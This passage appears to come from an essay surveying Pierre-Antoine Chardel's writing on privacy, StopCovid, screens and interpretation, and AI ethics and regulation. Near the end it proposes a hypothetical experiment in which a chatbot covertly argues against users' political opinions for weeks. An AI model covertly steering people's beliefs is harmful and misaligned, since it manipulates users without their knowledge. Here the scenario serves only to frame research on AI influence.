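The 2016 handbook contains the most definite proposals. Its main technical remedy is to give people several pseudonymous identities that nobody can link. It also recommends certification labels, guides to good practice, regular checks on whether the protections still work, and "data education" for all citizens. The handbook acknowledges that such systems need heavy public investment, as Germany's identity scheme showed, and that companies can often identify the person behind several pseudonyms by combining large datasets. The evidence on demand is also mixed. One study found that people bought more when they could stay anonymous, while Khatchatourov and others found no such link for official identities.

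The 2019 book is more ambitious but less definite. "Modulated autonomy" describes a condition without specifying what a legislator should change. Chardel's right to opacity is closer to a demand, and it has a political side. In the handbook's *Introduction*, Khatchatourov, Chardel and Levallois-Barth ask whether people need some opacity to express opposition at all, and mention the whistle-blower who reveals a danger to the public. An employee who knows that her company can trace every message may never report such a danger.

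Chardel and Khatchatourov developed the idea in "Identité, différence et droit au secret à l'ère numérique", published in the journal *Rue Descartes* in 2020. They had presented it at *Politique(s) du secret*, a 2019 study day that Chardel helped to organise at the Catholic Institute of Paris. The organisers described a society torn between calls for transparency and a new demand for secrecy, in private life but also in justice and the news media. Chardel and Khatchatourov argue that a right to secrecy protects identity and difference as well as information, because a person who can keep some things private can still become someone other than the person described in her file.

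Such a right needs limits, because secrecy also protects fraud and abuse. The handbook accepts that banks must identify their customers and that police must be able to find people who distribute child pornography. It does not say who should decide in harder cases, such as an anonymous account that harasses a politician. A workable right would need a rule for lifting the secrecy and a judge to apply it. The GDPR's right to erasure already provides part of this protection, since a person can sometimes make an organisation delete old data about her.

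### StopCovid

The French government released its contact-tracing app, StopCovid, on 2 June 2020. In *L'application StopCovid*, Benjamin Loveluck (2020) explains that the app kept a history of other users who had been near the phone. A user who tested positive could submit this history so that the system could alert those contacts. In *Fearing failures as a driver for design*, Cholez and colleagues (2023) recount that governments in more than 40 countries hoped such apps would relieve human tracers, get contacts tested and isolated, and speed up the return to normal life.

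The government stressed that the app was voluntary and that it detected nearby phones by Bluetooth without tracking anyone's location. The CNIL accepted it in opinions of April and May 2020, provided that it was temporary and that nobody suffered for refusing to use it. Although the app was voluntary, its legal basis was a public-interest task, which the CNIL preferred to consent.

Chardel opposed the app in a series of texts that year, and worked on the subject with Charolles and Delmas-Marty. According to the titles in TIB's list, the app was "ineffective" and a threat to democracy, and it was counterproductive to offer a technical solution to a problem that was not technical. The objection about democracy continues the argument of his article on the Intelligence Act, where he had warned that emergency measures become normal. Florence Rodhain's *Fact check* (2020) reports that specialists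 also distrusted the app, worrying that it contained a hidden tracker.

The critics were right about StopCovid's effectiveness. Nearly two million people downloaded the app in its first three weeks, but only 68 reported a positive test and it alerted just 14 contacts. In October President Macron announced a replacement, and Echo du Mardi's *Applications de traçage* (2020) presented the announcement as an admission that StopCovid had flopped. Rowe, Ngwenyama and Richet, in *Contact-tracing apps and alienation in the age of COVID-19*, attribute the failure to the app's design and adoption, and explain it through the idea of alienation. The critics may have contributed to the failure, because a contact-tracing app needs many users and public warnings discourage them.

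StopCovid's failure alone does not support the broader claim that technology was the wrong kind of answer. England and Wales launched an app in September 2020 that more than a quarter of the population used, and epidemiologists writing in *Nature* in 2021 estimated that it had prevented hundreds of thousands of infections by the end of 2020. In France, StopCovid's successor, TousAntiCovid, did better. Kurtaliqi, Zaman and Sohier argue that it helped to reassure the population despite the criticism. Reassuring people does not necessarily reduce infections, but it counts against the idea that such apps could only spread distrust.

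In July 2020 the CNIL found that the first version of StopCovid sent a user's whole contact history to the central server, although the official rules covered only close and prolonged contacts. The CNIL ordered the health ministry to correct this and other faults, and closed the case in September. The critics had reason to fear that the state would collect too much data, but the CNIL stopped the excess by enforcing limits that applied whether or not users had agreed.

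### Citizens and digital public services

People can't opt out of dealing with the tax office as they could with StopCovid. In 2023 Chardel published an article in the journal *Éthique publique* on how the digitisation of public services redefines the relation between citizens and the administration, rather than just moving existing forms onto a screen. A citizen who once explained her situation to an official may now have to fit it into a set of boxes, and a system may treat the result as a complete description of her.

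Consent offers little protection here. According to the GDPR's preamble, it is rarely free when a public authority asks for it, since a person who needs a benefit can't get it elsewhere. The 2016 handbook had already warned that officials might compare a person's library loans with their applications for allowances. Limits on the purposes for which data may be used address that danger directly, because an agency that collects data for one service may not freely use them for another.

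Automated decisions need further safeguards. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, though national law can permit them. French agencies must tell people when an algorithm has contributed to a decision about them and explain its main rules on request. If the rules do not account for a claimant's situation, an explanation will help her only if she can also reach an official with the time and authority to change the decision.

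## Screens, interpretation and artificial intelligence

In *L'empire du signal* ("The empire of the signal"), Chardel (2020) bases a theory of screens on the difference between signals and signs. A signal triggers a response or is processed automatically, while a sign needs someone to interpret it. A computer system that matches a claimant's answers against its rules is processing signals, whereas an official who listens to her has to work out what she means. Similarly, when a phone buzzes and its owner reaches for it without thinking, she is responding to a signal. If the message reads "Fine, do what you like", she has to decide whether the sender agrees or is angry, so she is reading a sign.

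### From writing to screens

Chardel argues that automated processing is taking over more and more of social life, and that people who rely on it get less practice in interpretation. He thinks screens are so useful that people hardly notice this loss, and that the usual warnings about addiction do not help them notice it. He looks for a remedy in theories of writing, the subject of his thesis. An author is absent when someone reads her text and has left some things unsaid, so the reader must supply part of the meaning. A review of the book in Revue Politique quotes Chardel's view that interpreting across this distance defines human beings as beings of culture. A screen image takes less work to interpret than a text, and viewers may simply believe what they see.

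In one example, about history, Chardel prefers the phrase "work of memory" to "duty of memory", which the French often use about past crimes, because a duty to remember can cut short critical inquiry into what happened. He also writes about offices where managers assume that constant communication helps people act together. He thinks the stream of messages leaves employees little time to write carefully or listen.

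The reviewer calls the essay dense and enriching, and notes that Chardel blames the passivity that screens can encourage more than the screens themselves. But the review is mostly a sympathetic summary and doesn't examine whether people have become worse interpreters. The answer may depend on the kind of reading. Teenagers are interpreting signs on a screen when they argue over whether a full stop in a text message means the sender is annoyed. Patience with long texts may still have declined. To find out, researchers would have to give comparable readers the same difficult text in different years and compare their interpretations.

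### The informational jar

In Ouishare's *Understanding our digital environment is the very condition of our freedom*, an interview from the time of the Covid health emergency, Chardel says that screen users live in an "informational jar". Like fish in a bowl, they keep meeting their own reflection, because digital services send their tastes and data back to them. He believes people become themselves through others, so he thinks the jar stops users from changing. He agrees with the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron that everyone needs some recognition from others and that social networks can provide it, but the search for recognition becomes a problem when it is compulsive.

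Researchers have found such jars, but have had more difficulty showing that they change people. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that most of what American users saw came from sources that shared their politics. In an experiment with some 23,000 users around the 2020 election, they cut this material by about a third for three months and found no measurable effect on political attitudes. Chardel is concerned with how a whole person forms over years, so the experiment does not refute him, but he needs separate evidence for that effect.

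Chardel then turns to the body, which sends signals before its owner speaks, since facial recognition systems can identify people at a distance. He says that our data and our bodies "speak for us", and that this infantilises us in the literal sense, since an infant cannot yet speak. At an automatic border gate, for example, a traveller looks into a camera and the gate opens or stays shut. She has no chance to explain that she has had facial surgery. TIB lists a 2019 text in which he had already linked the "empire of the signal" to social control through bodies, and *Corps connectés* ("Connected bodies") followed in 2022.

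Chardel also says that people lose freedom when they mistake data for reality. He borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's point that data are "obtained" rather than given. For example, a phone's step counter misses the steps its owner takes while the phone is lying on a table.

Chardel's idea of freedom is close to that of the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who denied that people have free will. Spinoza held that people feel free because they are aware of their desires but ignorant of what causes them, and that they become freer by understanding those causes. Chardel concludes that people today must learn to decipher machines and data flows, since these are among the causes of what they do. Oddly, he also says informational cocoons "neutralise" free will, which Spinoza thought nobody had. Chardel is more consistent if he means that cocoons make it harder for people to find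 out why they want what they want.

### Commentary and visible data

Chardel's main remedy is to bring the "art of commentary" to screens. French pupils learn to analyse texts from secondary school onwards, using methods literary critics developed over a long time, but they rarely learn to analyse images or streams of information. He wants them to interpret posts on social networks as well as stories about technology, such as the film *Her* and the series *Black Mirror*. He says citizens need to be able to interpret what they receive as well as speak for themselves. This takes some time alone and offline, which he thinks people have come to fear.

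A class could take a video feed and ask who made each item, what it leaves out and why the service placed it there. Even a very good reader cannot answer the last question by close reading. Unlike a poem, which is the same for every reader and is all on the page, a feed differs from one user to the next, and the rule that orders it is not visible in the feed.

This is why Chardel also wants to make data visible. He has noticed that most students do not react when he talks about biometrics, but a photograph of a face covered in measurements makes them uneasy. He pursued the idea with Olaf Avenati, a graphic designer at the school of art and design in Reims and his co-editor on *Datalogie* (2016). In a course they ran for management, engineering and design students, some students built a tool that showed in real time which companies were using a person's data. Someone who opened a news page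 with such a tool could see the names of companies she had never heard of.

A striking picture may alarm people, though, without showing them what the companies do with the data. Philippe Rivière's chapter in *Datalogie* is aptly titled "Visualising networks without panicking". Chardel says that the picture matters less than the work its viewers do with it. To measure that work, researchers could have one group of students use the tool and another read a plain list of the same companies, then check a month later what each group remembered and whether anyone had changed a setting.

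### From autonomous agents to ChatGPT

Chardel's work on AI began before the book. CERNA (2014), a French commission on research ethics in computing, lists him as a member in its opinion for roboticists. He later co-wrote *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018) with 12 others, as the white paper of ETHICAA, a project funded by the French national research agency (ANR). Computer scientists from Caen, Saint-Étienne and Paris worked on the project with the aerospace research centre ONERA, a software company and Chardel's team at the business school. According to ANR's *CONTINT*, they set out to represent ethical principles and conflicts formally, so that software could reason with them.

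The researchers gave a software agent separate models for tracking what its actions would cause, rating events as good or bad, and choosing the right action in the circumstances. They define a dilemma as a situation in which every available decision either has a bad consequence or is wrong in itself. They tried the models on textbook dilemmas and then on a simulated financial market, where agents judged one another's conduct before deciding whether to cooperate. One of their examples is an assistant for diabetic patients. If a patient reaches for a chocolate, the assistant could warn him or alert his doctor. Both patient and doctor would find it unbearable if the assistant called the doctor every time, so someone has to decide when the danger is serious enough.

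The white paper is notably modest in its claims. It insists that no machine will ever be "moral" or "ethical", because a value in a program is only a simplified, calculable version of what philosophers mean by the word. It advises developers against giving one ethical theory a weight of 0.6 and another 0.2, since nothing objective justifies the numbers. It also wants users to be able to understand a system and take back control of it, for instance by switching off its location tracking, to preserve as much of their free will as possible. It quotes the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who compared the human among machines to the conductor of an orchestra and called him the machines' living interpreter. Chardel's book on signals, published two years later, has the same theme.

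The writers illustrate the danger of bad interpretation with the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in March 2018. They write that the sensors detected her, but Uber had set the software to ignore harmless-looking obstacles for passengers' comfort. American investigators later found that the software had kept changing its classification of her and did not account for pedestrians outside crossings. Their finding changes the details but supports the general point, since the sensors did detect her and the fault lay in how engineers had designed the software to interpret the signal.

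ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, makes the contrast between signals and signs harder to draw. Chardel and four co-authors responded quickly with *ChatGPT, Socrate et moi* ("ChatGPT, Socrates and me"), a three-page piece in the April issue of the review *Esprit* (Avenati, Chardel and colleagues, 2023). In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words only repeat themselves when questioned. A chatbot does answer, and it can comment on a poem or a contract. Chardel could reply that its answer becomes a sign only when a reader interprets it. But then the danger depends on what the reader does. One student may copy the chatbot's commentary on a poem, while another may dispute it line by line and so read the poem more closely than she would have alone.

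He gave talks on the ethics of AI in 2020 and three more in 2024. One of the 2024 talks was on research and teaching, one on society, and one on what ethics can do as AI spreads rapidly into people's lives. TIB's list contains no title on the loss of human control over advanced AI.

The next book, *Vertigineux réseaux* ("Dizzying networks"), by Chardel and Virginie Martin of Kedge Business School (2025), is mostly about social networks. The collection grew out of a meeting in Versailles in November 2022. In the prologue, *Réseaux et tuyaux*, the series editors Denis, Hafsi and colleagues describe networks as ideological weapons and say that AI systems such as Grok 2 widen the scope for manipulation. Chardel and Martin are more cautious in their foreword. They ask whether machines are forcing thought into standard formats, but also whether such constraints could stimulate creativity, as strict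 formal rules did for the Oulipo group of writers. They even ask whether the fears about AI and social platforms are a "moral panic". In a chapter on protest, Chardel and Jessica Yi Yan Wong argue that networks can help an authoritarian state control its citizens, but can also help citizens resist and let exiles carry dissenting voices abroad.

### Responsibility under the AI Act

Chardel is less even-handed in *The eroded trust of the flow society*, an undated essay for the Austrian electrotechnical association (OVE) in which he cites the 2025 book. He again puts trust first, and thinks constant flows of information and a sense of impunity online are wearing it away. Discussing the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, he writes that globalised capitalism is "blurring the contours of responsibility", both legal and moral. He blames deterritorialisation, a theme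 of his earlier work on companies.

He gives no example, but suppose an employer in Lyon rejects an applicant based on the output of a screening tool that a company in Dublin built on an American model. The employer can blame the tool, the Dublin company can blame the model, and the applicant may not know that either exists.

The Act is partly an attempt to prevent this. It divides responsibility among several companies but specifies what each must do. It covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems' output is used there. It treats hiring as a high-risk use, so the Dublin company would have to test and document its tool, and the employer would have to assign a competent person to oversee it. The American developer would have to give the Dublin company technical information about the model.

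Chardel's claim is stronger on timing and compensation. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for hiring tools. The Act also gives an injured person no right to damages. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025. A revised directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, but it covers harms such as injury and damaged property and would not help the applicant in Lyon. She would have to rely on other law, such as anti-discrimination rules.

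Legal duties do not settle the moral questions. Chardel and the other ETHICAA writers had warned that engineers may settle for complying with a text and give the ethics no further thought. In the later essay he wants legal standards for trustworthy technology, but says that trust must still rest on people meeting face to face and keeping their word. This is true of colleagues and neighbours, but airline passengers trust inspectors and engineers they will never meet, and AI systems will often need that kind of trust.

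### Does AI weaken free will?

Chardel also writes in the OVE essay that AI systems tend to "impoverish the very exercise of our free will". He cites no study, and it is not obvious what a study would look for. If free will were a power to choose without any cause, no experiment could detect its loss. *Socio-philosophie des technologies numériques* (Chardel, 2022) offers a better starting point because it treats free will, responsibility and autonomy as lived experiences rather than abstract principles. Combined with the idea he takes from Spinoza, this suggests that people lose freedom when they understand less well what moves them.

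Researchers could test that by giving an AI assistant to some randomly chosen people and not to others. After several months, they would take the assistant away and compare how well the two groups weighed options, spotted bad arguments and explained their own choices. Chardel would be right about these users if they did worse than the others, especially if they could not tell what had influenced them. If they did as well or better, perhaps because the assistant had shown them objections they would have missed, the result would count against him.

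A second experiment could test whether AI influences people mainly without their knowledge, as Chardel's language of cocoons suggests. For several weeks, a chatbot would covertly argue against some users' opinion of an economic policy whenever the policy came up. With other users, it would argue openly in a single conversation. Chardel's view would gain support if the covert approach changed more minds, but hidden influence would look less important than he suggests if the open approach did.

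Even if the covert effect were weak, that would not settle the matter. This chatbot would argue only when the subject arose, whereas a recommendation system selects what someone sees every day. A small shift that a person cannot trace is also a loss of freedom in Spinoza's sense.

A strong result for the open chatbot would be harder to interpret, because a person who changes her mind after hearing a good argument is using her judgement. A large effect would not by itself show that she was less free. It would also matter whether the chatbot's arguments were accurate and whether she could give her reasons afterwards. The AI Act similarly does not ban persuasion as such, but it bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so cause significant harm.

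### Literacy and the design of algorithms

Chardel objects to the consent model partly because it leaves each user alone with a company, and a critic could object that his call for literacy does the same. A nurse coming off a night shift is unlikely to analyse her news feed, and if she did, the company could change it the next day. People who already read well may also benefit most from lessons in commentary.

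Chardel answers that the work has to be collective. In the Ouishare interview he says people must get out of the "hyper-individualisation" that constant connection produces, and he wants engineers, computer scientists, designers and artists to study digital systems together. In the OVE essay he puts more emphasis on changing the systems themselves, which he wants designers to make more secure and readable. He follows the philosopher Anne Alombert, who contrasts the early web, where people chose which links to follow, with recommendation algorithms that direct them. She proposes "contributory" recommendations, based on citizens' judgements of quality instead of a company's choices and the number of views. Chardel also mentions Wikipedia, the decentralised social network Mastodon and AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems.

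Wikipedia shows that volunteers can judge quality together, but it has detailed rules and experienced editors to enforce them. A video platform receives far more material, and an organised group could rate its own videos highly and bury its opponents'. Alombert's scheme would need a way to decide whose judgements count.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which Chardel cites with approval, relies less on users' effort. Platforms must state the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer at least one version that does not use profiling. The nurse would have to find the setting, but she could use that version without training in commentary.

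Chardel goes further and suggests that real power is moving from the companies that own the networks to those who can build tools to interpret them. He and Martin had left this question open in their foreword, which was probably the better position. A researcher who works out how a platform ranks posts cannot change the ranking, and she usually depends on the company for her data. However, the same European law gives approved researchers a right to some of that data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. Regulators can then use the researchers' findings to demand changes.
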